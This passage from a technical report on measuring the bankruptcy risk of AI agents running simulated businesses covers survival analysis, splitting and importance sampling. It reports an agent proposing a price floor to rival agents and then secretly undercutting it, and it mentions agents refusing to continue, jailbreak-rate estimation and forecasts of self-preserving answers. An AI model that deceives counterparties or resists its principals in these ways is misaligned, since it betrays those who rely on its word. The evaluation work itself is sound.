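With separate seeds, the last term disappears. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested this in a simulated economy, comparing government policies with and without a basic income on 22 seeds. Most of the correlations were above 0.9. In one comparison, basic income lowered a standard measure of wealth inequality by 0.039, with a 95% interval of 0.027 to 0.052 when the analysis used the pairing. When it ignored the pairing, the interval from the same 44 runs went from a reduction of 0.097 to an increase of 0.018, leaving the direction of the effect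 unclear.

Pairing helps much less with bankruptcy counts. Sharma's seeds fixed all the randomness in the simulation, but a language model makes random choices that the simulator's seed doesn't control. In the example of calm and harsh markets, the correlation between two equally risky agents' bankruptcies is only 0.19, so 60 paired runs give about the same precision as 74 unpaired ones. Pairing can also make the comparison less precise. If one agent tends to fail in booms because it expands too fast, and the other in slumps because it holds too much stock, their results are negatively correlated and separate seeds would be better.

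A new seed for every run is best for measuring one agent's ruin probability. When two agents are compared on the same seeds, the differences between markets cancel out if the gap between the agents' ruin probabilities is the same on every seed. In that case, 30 seeds with one run each and ten seeds with three runs each are equally good.

With one run per agent on each seed, only the seeds where exactly one agent fails help to compare them. Suppose that on 30 seeds both agents fail three times, only A fails eight times, and only B fails once. If the agents were equally risky, a split at least as uneven as eight to one would occur about 4% of the time. Ignoring the pairing and comparing 11 failures in 30 with 4 in 30 gives about 7%.

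Two agents can face different markets even when their runs use the same seed. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains that many simulators take all their random numbers from a single sequence. If one agent's extra e-mail to a supplier uses up a number, every later event gets a different one, and the two agents soon face different customers and shocks. One solution is to calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "demand for product 12 on day 40". CEO-Bench takes the simpler approach of giving each part of the simulator its own sequence, so an agent that pays for market research discovers new customer groups in the same order, whatever it does elsewhere.

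### Using the day of each ruin

A count of bankruptcies ignores when they happened and has no good way to treat runs that stopped for other reasons. The Kaplan–Meier curve, the standard estimate of a survival curve, handles both. At each ruin, it multiplies the current survival share by the fraction of runs still in progress that got past that point:

*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − ruins / runs still in progress), over all ruins up to time *t*

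Suppose an evaluator starts ten one-year runs. Three end in ruin, and two stop early because of a refusal and a server failure.

| Month | Runs still in progress | Event | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | ruin | 90% |
| 5 | 9 | model refuses to continue | 90% |
| 7 | 8 | ruin | 90% × 7/8 = 79% |
| 8 | 7 | server fails | 79% |
| 10 | 6 | ruin | 79% × 5/6 = 66% |
| 12 | 5 | test ends | 66% |

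The estimated one-year ruin probability is 34%, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Counting the two interrupted runs as survivors would give 30%, leaving them out would give 38%, and counting them as ruined would give 50%.

The method assumes that the interrupted runs had the same prospects as the others. This is probably true of runs stopped by a server failure, but it may not be true of runs stopped by a refusal. If the model tends to refuse when the company is in trouble, the curve is too optimistic. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) first tested some models on free accounts, which reached their daily limits after the short tasks but before the long ones. These interruptions raised the models' apparent success rates by up to 15%.

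*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies survival analysis to language-model agents in episodes of up to 20 steps, where the event is the agent's decision to end the episode by making a claim. It also models the hazard *h* directly:

log(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = α_*t* + *xβ*

Here α_*t* is a baseline for step *t*, *x* describes the agent and its conditions, and *β* measures their effect. For a business, *x* could include how many weeks of fixed costs the remaining cash would cover. A handful of ruins is enough to estimate the effects of one or two such factors at most.

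The same work reports the area under the survival curve, which is the average time survived up to the horizon. In the ten-run example it is 10.3 months out of 12. This is more useful than the average time to ruin among failed runs, which ignores the runs that survived. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents as merchants starting with $100, runs four sessions of 50 periods per model and reports the median period of bankruptcy among the sessions that failed. By that measure, an agent that fails in period 5 of one session and survives the other three looks worse than one that fails in period 40 of every session. TERMS-Bench also reports the share of sessions survived, which would be 75% for the first agent and 0% for the second.

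Survival times help most when many runs fail. Grok 4.20 and GLM 5.1 both went bankrupt in all three of their CEO-Bench runs, so the bankruptcy counts don't distinguish them, but Grok lasted 36 days on average and GLM lasted 156. With only three runs each, this difference could be due to chance. If two agents had the same constant daily risk of bankruptcy, their average survival times would still differ by at least this factor about 10% of the time.

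When no run fails, survival times add no information about the probability of ruin over the length of a run. Three 500-day runs without a ruin provide 1,500 days of survival. If the daily risk of ruin is constant, its 95% upper limit is 0.2%, which compounds to 63% over 500 days. Counting the runs as three successes in three attempts gives the same 63% limit.

### Why CVaR and the worst run are unstable

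Evaluators sometimes report the worst few results instead of a ruin probability. These measures also need many runs, because few runs land in the tail of the distribution. The worst of five runs has only a 23% chance of falling in an agent's worst 5% of outcomes. Evaluators need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such outcome.

CVaR has the same problem. For example, if an agent ends with nothing in 4% of runs and $10,000 in the rest, its true 5% CVaR is $2,000. With 20 runs, the worst 5% is a single run, so the estimate is $10,000 if no run fails, which happens 44% of the time, and $0 otherwise. Even with 100 runs, the estimate has a 37% chance of being $0 and a 23% chance of being $6,000 or more.

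When there are only a few runs, the difference between two agents' CVaRs depends largely on whether each agent happened to have a ruin. It is clearer to report the number of ruins, with an interval for the ruin rate, and to describe the surviving runs separately. CVaR becomes useful once the sample contains many tail runs.

### Projecting to a longer horizon

The most influential work on how AI agents' success changes with time concerns tasks. METR, a research organisation, tests agents on software and research tasks and records how long each takes a human. From these results Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If *T*₅₀ is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length *t* is

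*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t* / *T*₅₀)

*T*₅₀ is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. Under this model, the task length an agent completes 80% of the time is about a third of *T*₅₀, and the length it completes 99% of the time is about a seventieth. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted third given the noise. If bankruptcy follows the same model, an agent with a 99% chance of surviving one year has a half-life of 69 years.

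Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t* / *λ*)^*κ*)

The scale *λ* sets how long the agent typically lasts. The hazard is constant if *κ* is 1, falls over time if *κ* is below 1 and rises if *κ* is above 1. Hamilton estimated that *κ* was below 1 for every model tested, with values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, and 0.37 for humans. The curve fitted no better overall than the one METR uses, and each fitted better for seven models.

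Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because of these results. But Ord noted that the Weibull and METR curves give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time, and that the data aren't enough to tell which curve is right.

The shape matters just as much for a business. Agent A, from the start of this report, survives 12 months in 69% of runs. The table shows its projected survival for three values of *κ*.

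| *κ* | Ruined in month 1 | Survival at 12 months | At 24 months | At 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (falling hazard) | 7.9% | 69% | 57% | 38% |
| 1 (constant) | 3.0% | 69% | 48% | 16% |
| 1.5 (rising) | 0.9% | 69% | 36% | 2% |

We can distinguish between the rows by the dates of the ruins, but not by the number of ruins at 12 months. When most runs survive, the standard error of *κ* is roughly *κ* divided by the square root of the number of ruins. Distinguishing a *κ* of 0.6 from a *κ* of 1 therefore takes about 25 ruins, or 80 one-year runs of agent A.

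Hamilton's estimates might only reflect a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Zhao tests for this with pairs of runs. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. If the pairs succeed more often, the hazard rises during a task.

Zhao applied the test to two releases of METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older release, the results suggested a rising hazard for the five leading models. The evidence for a rising hazard was weaker in the newer release, and it disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao excluded tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured.

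The test assumes that repeated runs are independent, that long tasks have the same mix of difficulty as short ones, and that a long task starts out like a short one. An evaluator can't check the last assumption with METR's data because each task has only one length. But in a simulated business, every 24-month run passes through month 12, so the evaluator can observe the hazard at each stage.

METR (2026) cautioned in January that its time horizon measures how much human work an agent can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long the agent can work independently. In March, METR (2026) added that its estimates depend more on the choice of analysis as models solve more of its tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

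### Two studies of longer tasks

Two 2026 studies directly measured how agents perform as tasks get longer. Khanal and colleagues gave ten open models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. They ran each task three times with each of two agent designs, making 23,392 attempts in total. With the simpler design, the average success rate was 76.3% on tasks that take a human up to five minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1% on longer tasks.

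They describe the decline as faster than a constant failure rate would produce, but this depends on how length is measured. They treat the longest tasks, which take a human 30 minutes to two hours, as about four times as long as the shortest. In human time they are at least 24 times as long, and a constant failure rate per minute would reduce 76% to about 0.2%, not 52%. The decline also depended heavily on the type of task. A score that gives credit for partly finished work fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing, where tasks that take a human a long time sometimes took an agent just four to eight actions.

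The study also reports "meltdown" rates of up to 19%, but these are a poor substitute for counting failures. The meltdown alarm is based on how varied the tools in an agent's last five actions are, and the published threshold requires at least four different tools. A competent agent might well use that many, and an agent stuck repeating one action would never set off the alarm. On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 had the highest meltdown rates, at 19% and 13%, but also the best partial-credit scores.

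In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine mostly older models in 10,664 attempts at artificial tasks with an exact number of steps, such as updating account balances or following a hidden chain of links. A constant chance of failure per step fitted the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. On the hidden chain, seven of the nine models always succeeded with two steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16.

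Some models' success rates instead fell sharply as the number of steps increased. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with four steps, but succeeded 87% of the time with eight and 13% with 16. A constant failure rate per step that gives 13% success at 16 steps would give only 60% at four. Testing this model with up to four steps would not have revealed the later drop.

The fall in average accuracy per step, from 0.58 in the first third of an attempt to 0.44 in the last, doesn't establish Mittal's further claim that the hazard rises during an attempt. A hazard is calculated only from attempts that haven't yet failed, whereas this average seems to include attempts that had already gone wrong. Mittal finds that agents rarely recover from an error, so accuracy would then fall over time even if the chance of a first error never changed.

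For other benchmarks, Mittal projects 42% success over eight steps from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61^8 is about 2%.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured time differently and used different mixtures of tasks. The same agent can have different hazard shapes depending on whether time is measured in human minutes, agent steps or simulated days. None of the studies provides a value of *κ* that an evaluator could reasonably apply to a business.

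### Why bankruptcy follows a different pattern

In most of these tests, one serious mistake fails the task. A business can survive many mistakes as long as it has cash, so its hazard depends on its bank balance as well as on how often the agent errs.

An agent that loses money steadily has almost no chance of ruin at first and a very high chance when its cash runs out. Gemini 3 Flash's three bankruptcies in CEO-Bench came at day 137 on average, with a standard deviation of only 10 days. If the hazard were constant, three runs would be this close together less than 1% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro's average was day 136. The two models may have spent money at similar rates, or a difficult period in the market could have affected both, since they shared a seed. Runs on other seeds would help distinguish these explanations. GLM 5.1's bankruptcies were far more spread out, with a standard deviation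 of 130 days, so one hazard shape wouldn't fit every model even in the same market.

The hazard can also depend on when events occur in the simulation. In *Procedural Graphs*, the simulated lending company faces three economic crises. The hazard probably jumps around each one, and a smooth curve fitted to the months before the first crisis would miss those jumps.

By contrast, a profitable agent's risk of ruin tends to fall over time, because it builds up cash. The $500 agent in the insurance example has a 3.7% chance of ruin in its first year. Projecting that rate forward gives a 31% chance of ruin within ten years, but the agent's true chance of ever being ruined is 6.6% if the owner leaves the profits in the business.

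Projecting from past bankruptcies underestimates the risk for an agent that is running out of money. Kimi K2.6 had no bankruptcies, so its estimated hazard is zero, even though it had almost no cash left. An evaluator would do better to look at its balance and recent losses, or to let the three runs continue.

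## Reaching rare events that ordinary runs miss

Suppose an owner will deploy an agent only if its ruin probability is about 0.1% or lower. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, give the number of ordinary runs it takes to estimate a small probability *p* with a typical relative error of δ:

runs ≈ 1 / (*p* × δ²)

Estimating a ruin probability of 0.1% with a relative error of 10% takes 100,000 ordinary runs. At the lower CEO-Bench price of about $67 a run, these would cost about $6.7 million, while the agent being tested manages $1 million.

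A much smaller test gives almost no information. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that when an event's probability is far below 1/*n*, a sample of *n* almost never contains the event.

Engineers who study bridges, aircraft and communication networks also need to estimate the probability of failures that are too rare to show up in ordinary simulations. They often use multilevel splitting, which starts new simulations from points where earlier ones were already close to failure, or importance sampling, which makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects the estimate for that change.

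### Multilevel splitting

A business that runs out of cash usually spends some time short of cash first. Falling into that state is fairly common, and so is going bankrupt from there. Splitting estimates these chances separately. The evaluator:

1. chooses several cash levels between the starting capital and ruin
2. runs the agent many times, pausing each run when cash first drops below the highest level
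3. saves the simulator and the agent's memory at that moment
4. restarts many copies from the saved states, with new random events, and lets each one continue to the next level or the horizon
5. repeats this down to ruin, then multiplies together the shares of runs that reached each level

For example, an agent might start with $500, with levels at $300, $150 and $0.

| Stage | Runs | Runs that reach the lower level | Share |
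|---|---|---|---|
| $500 to $300 | 275 | 55 | 0.2 |
| $300 to $150 | 275 | 55 | 0.2 |
| $150 to $0 | 275 | 69 | 0.25 |

In the second and third stages, each of the 55 saved states supplies five copies. The estimated ruin probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 1%. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) notes that this product is unbiased if the runs are independent and start from the same distribution of states.

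A share based on *n* independent runs, each with a chance *p* of reaching the lower level, has a relative variance of (1 − *p*)/(*np*). When these variances are small, the relative variance of the product is roughly their sum. Here the sum is (4 + 4 + 3)/275 = 0.04, so the typical error is 20%. Ordinary simulation would need 2,475 full runs to achieve the same error. The 825 runs used here are also shorter, because many stop when they reach a level and the copies start partway through the year.

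Splitting also produces more failures to study, yielding 69 ruins compared with about 25 in the 2,475 ordinary runs. An evaluator might discover, for example, that most ruins began with the same kind of oversized order. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of study exploration and treats it as a separate stage from estimation.

The saving is larger for rarer events. With three stages that each have a 10% chance, estimating a 0.1% ruin probability to within 10% takes 8,100 partial runs instead of 100,000 full ones. If a 50% error is acceptable, 324 partial runs are enough. Those 324 runs would cost at most $22,000 at CEO-Bench's lower price and would usually be enough to tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk.

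### When splitting works

The figures above assume all the copies in a stage are independent and equally likely to reach the next level, but five copies of one saved state share the same stock, debts and notes. If half of the saved states have a 5% chance of reaching the next level and half have a 35% chance, the correlation between copies of the same state is 0.14, and 275 copies give an estimate about as precise as 176 independent ones would.

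Subset simulation is a close relative of splitting that creates new runs by slightly changing the random inputs of old ones. Beck and Zuev give a formula that allows for the dependence between these runs. By this formula, the method is about 800 times as efficient as ordinary simulation for a one-in-a-million event, but only about three times as efficient at 0.1% and no more efficient at 1%. An evaluator who expects a ruin probability of 1% or more should probably use ordinary runs, which are much simpler. For rarer ruin, repeating the splitting procedure a few times gives a more reliable error estimate than the formula for independent runs. It also makes sense to test splitting first with very little starting capital, where ruin is common enough to check the answer against ordinary runs.

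A saved state has to include everything that affects what happens next. For a business agent, this means unanswered e-mails, deliveries in transit, and the model's conversation history and notes. *Belayer* (2026), a system for training language-model agents, saves the environment while the model is producing its next response, so that a run can resume in a fresh copy after a crash. Splitting also requires resuming from a saved state, but with new random numbers for each copy so that the copies don't repeat the same events. Splitting can't work with real customers, because nobody can return them to an earlier state.

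Each copy also inherits its parent's market. Beck and Zuev list this as a disadvantage of splitting, since a copy must keep its parent's settings even when the evaluator is unsure what they should be. If some seeds produce harsh markets and others calm ones, the first stage should cover many seeds, because the later stages won't add any.

Choosing the levels is difficult because it requires a good measure of progress toward the event. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) explains that splitting becomes more efficient the better this measure reflects the real chance of the event, and calls finding a good one "highly non-trivial". Cash plus expected receipts, minus bills due in the next two weeks, would probably be a better measure than cash alone, which leaves out money that the shop owes or will soon receive.

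Signals from the model itself seem less promising. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that a model's uncertainty partway through a long research task was of limited use in predicting failure. In *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), failed attempts drifted gradually from the usual sequence of steps, but at the halfway point they were statistically indistinguishable from successful ones. Splitting suits gradual failures in principle, but levels based on this drift would identify most failing runs late.

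The evaluator can also set the levels from the results. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes an adaptive version that keeps a fixed fraction of the runs closest to the event at each stage. If that fraction were one fifth, the first level would be the cash balance that the worst fifth of runs fell below.

Researchers have begun to use such methods on language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applied adaptive splitting to models' internal activations and got fewer estimates of exactly zero. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used subset simulation to estimate how often jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, would succeed across a large population of users. The method learns its measure of progress from labelled examples of failures and normal cases. Its estimates were within 2.6% of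 the reference values on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. Using the same approach on a business agent would require recorded examples of ruin, which an evaluator is unlikely to have if the agent is fairly safe.

Splitting on cash doesn't help when one loss is enough to cause ruin, as with heavy-tailed losses. An agent with $300 may be no more likely to make a $5,000 mistake than one with $500, so restarting from $300 doesn't make the mistake any easier to find.

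### Importance sampling

Suppose a supplier has a 1% chance of failing each month, and the agent can survive one failure in a year but not two. The agent's one-year ruin probability is 0.62%, and estimating this to within 10% would take about 16,000 ordinary runs.

The evaluator can instead raise the monthly chance of failure to 10% in the simulator, so that 34% of runs end in ruin. Each run then gets a weight, called the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of its shocks at the true rate divided by their probability at the raised rate. For a 12-month run with *k* failures, the weight is

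*w* = (0.01/0.10)^*k* × (0.99/0.90)^(12 − *k*)

A run with two failures gets a weight of 0.026, and one with three gets 0.0024. To estimate the true ruin probability, the evaluator adds up the weights of the ruined runs and divides by the total number of runs. About 310 runs now give an error of 10%.

The agent's choices don't appear in the weight. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of every shock and every choice, each given what came before. The evaluator changed only the probabilities of the shocks, so the terms for the agent's choices cancel. The method therefore works with a commercial model even if the evaluator can't see its internal probabilities. It also remains valid if the agent becomes more cautious after several failures, as long as nothing in its instructions reveals the raised rate.

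In the classical insurance model, the adjustment coefficient *R* gives an especially good way to change the losses. *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* derives it by making a loss of size *x* more frequent by a factor of *e*^(*Rx*). For the $500 agent from the insurance example, whose *R* is 0.005, losses then arrive every 8 days instead of every 10, and average $50 instead of $40. The agent now loses $1.25 a day on average, so every run ends in ruin, with weight

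*w* = *e*^(−*R*(500 + *D*))

where *D* is how far below zero the cash ends up. Without *D*, the weight would be Lundberg's 8.2% bound. Including it brings the average down to the exact answer of 6.6%. The weights vary so little that about four runs give an error of 10%, compared with roughly 1,400 ordinary ones.

The example shows how much a well-chosen change can save, but an evaluator shouldn't expect savings close to this with a real agent, whose decisions affect its losses. *A characterization of ruin-inducing probability measures in a renewal risk model* (2026) extends the approach to a fixed horizon by stopping each run at ruin or the horizon, whichever comes first.

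Heavy-tailed losses have no adjustment coefficient, so they need a different approach. *Finite-time ruin probabilities under large-claim reinsurance treaties for heavy-tailed claim sizes* (2019) describes a method that randomly chooses, before each simulation, between the ordinary distribution and one that guarantees several very large losses. Mixing in ordinary runs is a sensible precaution for AI agents too, because if half the runs use the true rates and the weights account for the mixture, no weight can exceed 2.

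### Long runs and language models

Each extra month multiplies a run's weight by another ratio, so the weights become more unequal. Effective sample size, a common measure of how much information weighted runs contain, is the number of runs divided by the average squared weight. With the supplier's failure rate raised from 1% to 10%, 300 runs contain about as much information as 107 ordinary runs over 12 months, but fewer than two over 60 months. Raising the rate to only 2% would increase the 60-month figure to about 220, but the evaluator would see far fewer failures.

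Raising the rate of one risk in the simulation can also hide ruins that have a different cause. At the true rate, 55% of five-year runs have no supplier failure, but at the raised rate fewer than 0.2% have none. If the agent sometimes orders too much after years of reliable deliveries, the evaluator would almost never see the resulting ruins, and each one that did appear would have a weight of about 300. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) warns that badly chosen importance sampling can be much worse than ordinary simulation.

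Reweighting a language model's own choices is much harder. The evaluator needs the probability of every token the model writes, under both the original model and a version altered to make more mistakes, and many commercial services don't provide these. Even with full access, small differences between the two sets of probabilities compound over a long run. Andon Labs says a model writes at least 60 million tokens in a year of *Vending-Bench 2*. If the probabilities typically differ by 0.1% per token, and the differences are unrelated across tokens, a run whose weight is one standard deviation above the typical weight counts about 2,300 times as much as a typical run.

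Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) made progress on this problem for short texts in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Their work is motivated by agents that might, for example, delete a production database. They train a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original, and then weight the copy's outputs to estimate how likely the event is under the original model. The training needs no examples of the event itself, because it can reward something related, such as issuing a delete command when the event is a successful deletion.

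The tests covered more than 300 rare events, such as the appearance of a particular token, on two small models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For token events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even when training was counted. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

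Yang and colleagues caution that stable weights don't prove the copy has covered every way the event might happen. Their token tests also used outputs of at most 50 tokens, while running a vending machine for a year requires more than a million times as many. For a business agent, it seems better to reweight the simulator's shocks and leave the model unchanged.

### Stress scenarios

A stress scenario forces a shock to happen and measures how often the agent is ruined. The evaluator can then multiply this by an outside estimate of how often the shock occurs. These illustrative figures assume at most one shock a year:

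| Event during the year | Chance | Ruin probability if it happens | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main supplier fails | 5% | 10% | 0.5 points |
| Demand collapses | 2% | 30% | 0.6 points |
| Bank freezes the account | 1% | 60% | 0.6 points |
| None of these | 92% | 1% | 0.9 points |

The overall ruin probability is 2.6%. The frozen account is six times as likely as the supplier failure to cause ruin once it happens, but the two contribute similar amounts to the total because the freeze is rarer. With 30 runs for each row, sampling error in the three stress scenarios adds only about 0.3 percentage points to the typical error of the total. The ordinary runs add about 1.7 points, so most extra runs should go there. The assumed chances may be a larger source of error, and more runs won't improve them.

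The details of a scenario can determine its result. If a supplier fails after taking payment, the agent loses both cash and stock, but a failure before payment only delays sales. Demand might collapse for a week or a year. A frozen account leaves net worth unchanged but prevents the agent from paying its bills. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a two-week freeze would close the business however well the agent behaved, unless it had another way to pay the daily fee. Such a scenario doesn't help distinguish better agents from worse ones, but it should still count toward the overall risk.

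The evaluator should also vary the date of the freeze at random, because a freeze in the first month, when the agent has little cash, is very different from one in month ten. Choosing the worst possible moment would test how the agent handles an opponent rather than bad luck.

### Sensitivity curves

Nobody knows exactly how often suppliers fail, so a single ruin probability can be misleading. A sensitivity curve shows how that probability changes with the frequency or size of a shock. The table extends the supplier example to a failure so long that the agent can't recover from even one.

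| Monthly chance of failure | One-year ruin probability, short failures (two cause ruin) | One-year ruin probability, long failures (one causes ruin) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 6% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 11% |
| 2% | 2.3% | 22% |
| 5% | 12% | 46% |
| 10% | 34% | 72% |

When failures are rare, doubling the chance of a short failure makes ruin almost four times as likely, because ruin takes two of them. Doubling the chance of a long failure only doubles the risk, because one is enough. How steeply the risk of ruin rises with the failure rate therefore suggests how many failures the agent can absorb.

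Importance sampling can estimate the probability of ruin at several failure rates from one set of runs. After running the agent with a 10% monthly failure rate, the evaluator can reweight the results for rates of 0.5%, 1% or 2%. The estimates for the lowest rates have the largest relative errors because their weights are the most uneven. Changing the length of the failure usually requires new runs, unless the original runs included a range of lengths. *Global sensitivity analysis of rare event probabilities* (2021) uses subset simulation to reduce the computation this kind of analysis requires.

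*ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests agents at several fault levels, from no faults to failures in 25–30% of calls to outside tools. A similar test for a business agent would replace the tool faults with late deliveries or lost payments, and count the runs that end in ruin. The evaluator should include several intermediate levels, because performance may not fall steadily as conditions get harder. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) varied one source of difficulty at a time in a simulated world with spreading hazards. The effects differed between models, and harder conditions sometimes improved results. An agent that passes the most extreme test could therefore fail a milder one, perhaps because only a severe shock makes it stop spending.

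### Forecasting rare mistakes

Another approach is to extrapolate from behaviour that is already measurable. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, estimated the probability that a model would respond to each of many queries in a harmful way. Even when no harmful response appears in a test, some queries are much closer to producing one than others. If query *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful response across all the queries is

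1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Much of this risk often comes from the few highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these top probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. Their method converts each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is, and extends the line to a larger number of queries.

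For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 decisions has a 1 in 10^6 chance of a ruinous mistake, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in decisions, the most dangerous of 10,000 would have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast how likely the most effective of 90,000 queries would be to get dangerous chemical or biological information from models. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, their method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice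 questions.

Forecasts that can be off by a factor of ten are too imprecise for approving an agent at a 0.1% limit, since a forecast of 0.1% could mean 1%. But the method covers the single large mistakes that splitting on cash misses. An evaluator could save the simulator's state before each of 1,000 payments or orders, have the agent make each decision several hundred times, and record how often the decision is ruinous. Each sample would require only one decision instead of a whole run. Very small probabilities would still be hard to measure this way, a problem Jones and colleagues mostly avoided by using the model's own token probabilities.

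The forecast also assumes that future decisions come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distribution changes. It probably will change in a business, because an agent short of cash faces different choices from a prosperous one. Saving the decisions made at low cash levels in splitting runs would cover some of this difference.

### Events that the simulator cannot produce

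The main objection to all these methods is that they can't reveal an event that is impossible in the simulator. If the simulated bank never freezes an account, a million runs will contain no freezes, and methods that raise the rate of rare events can't help because the simulator has no freeze rate to raise. The estimate may be very precise and still leave out the most likely cause of ruin. Henkes and colleagues found a similar limit for records of past losses.

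Evaluators can cover more of the rare events that ordinary runs miss by adding to their tests events from bankruptcy cases, insurance claims and reports of agents' mistakes. They can do this without knowing how likely each event is. If a flood ruins the agent in 80% of runs that include one, that is worth reporting even if nobody knows how often floods happen.

Testers can also simulate the effects of rare events instead of their causes. A flood, a fine and a stolen payment all take cash out of the business, so removing $100, $200 or $400 on a random day covers many causes that nobody thought to list. This works less well when the cause affects how the agent responds. For example, an agent might handle a $400 fine sensibly but respond to a $400 theft by sending the thief more money.

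It takes a lot of experience with real businesses to put even a rough limit on the risk from events missing from the simulator. If 50 similar businesses each operated for a year and no such event ruined any of them, the 95% upper limit on the yearly risk would still be about 6%. A simulated ruin probability of 0.1% should therefore come with a list of the events it covers. Reducing its relative error from 20% to 10% is a poor use of money if a missing event could add several percentage points to the probability.

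## Testing survival against hostile suppliers, customers and competitors

The methods described so far treat shocks as random, like a flood that is as likely to hit a rich shop as a poor one. They can badly underestimate the ruin probability of an agent that deals with people, or with other agents, who want its money. A dishonest supplier, for example, can wait until a shop is short of cash, when the same loss does more harm, and can try a new trick if the first one fails.

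### What an opponent changes

Suppose each hostile message has a 1% chance of fooling an agent. Over 200 messages, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^200 = 87%

A shop with 70 customers would receive about 200 hostile messages if each customer sent three. To keep the total risk that any of them succeeds down to 1%, no more than about one such message in 20,000 could succeed.

The formula assumes that the messages are independent, so it can overstate or understate the risk. An agent that recognises a trick once may recognise it every time, so repeating it 200 times would achieve nothing. But an opponent that learns from each refusal will succeed more than 1% of the time on its later attempts.

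What happens after the opponent's first success matters even more for ruin. Say the agent has $500, earns nothing and loses $5 whenever a message fools it. If its mistakes are random, it makes about two in 200 messages and loses $10. Ruin would take 101 separate mistakes, which is practically impossible. If the opponent instead keeps sending whatever worked, and the agent never notices, a first success within the first 100 messages is enough to ruin it, and the chance of that is 63%.

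Opponents can also choose when to cause a loss. Suppose an agent's balance is below $200 on 15 days of the year and well above it on the rest. A $200 loss on a random day has about a 4% chance of closing the business at once. A supplier who knows the balance can cause the same loss on one of those 15 days and be certain of closing the business. The agent may reveal a low balance by paying late or asking for credit.

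The usual form of Lundberg's bound doesn't apply when suppliers, customers or competitors are hostile, because it requires losses to be independent. The worst-case version still applies, but only if there is a limit on the harm an opponent can do.

### Suppliers and rivals in simulations

Some suppliers in *Vending-Bench 2* quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, offering one deal and then substituting a worse one. Andon Labs added these suppliers after running real vending machines. Even the honest suppliers try to get as much as they can out of the agent. The best models either negotiate persistently or find better suppliers.

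The top ten models on the leaderboard had no bankruptcies in 50 runs, so leading models can survive suppliers this hostile. But the leaderboard shows only a single balance for the year, which is also affected by late deliveries, supplier failures and refund demands. We can't tell how much the dishonest suppliers cost without a second set of runs in which every supplier is honest.

*Vending-Bench Arena* adds competition by having several agents run vending machines at the same location. The agents may trade or cooperate, but each gets its own score. In a 2026 test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed for a simulated year and could e-mail one another under pseudonyms. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol cut its own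 price to $2.14.

The cut reduced its profit per bottle from 65 cents to 64, so it needed to sell only about 2% more bottles to increase its total profit. Its rivals had to choose between losing customers and cutting their own prices. If a price war pushed the price down to $1.50, nobody would earn anything on drinks, and the daily fee would slowly use up each agent's cash. Rivals can therefore ruin an agent even if it makes no obvious mistake.

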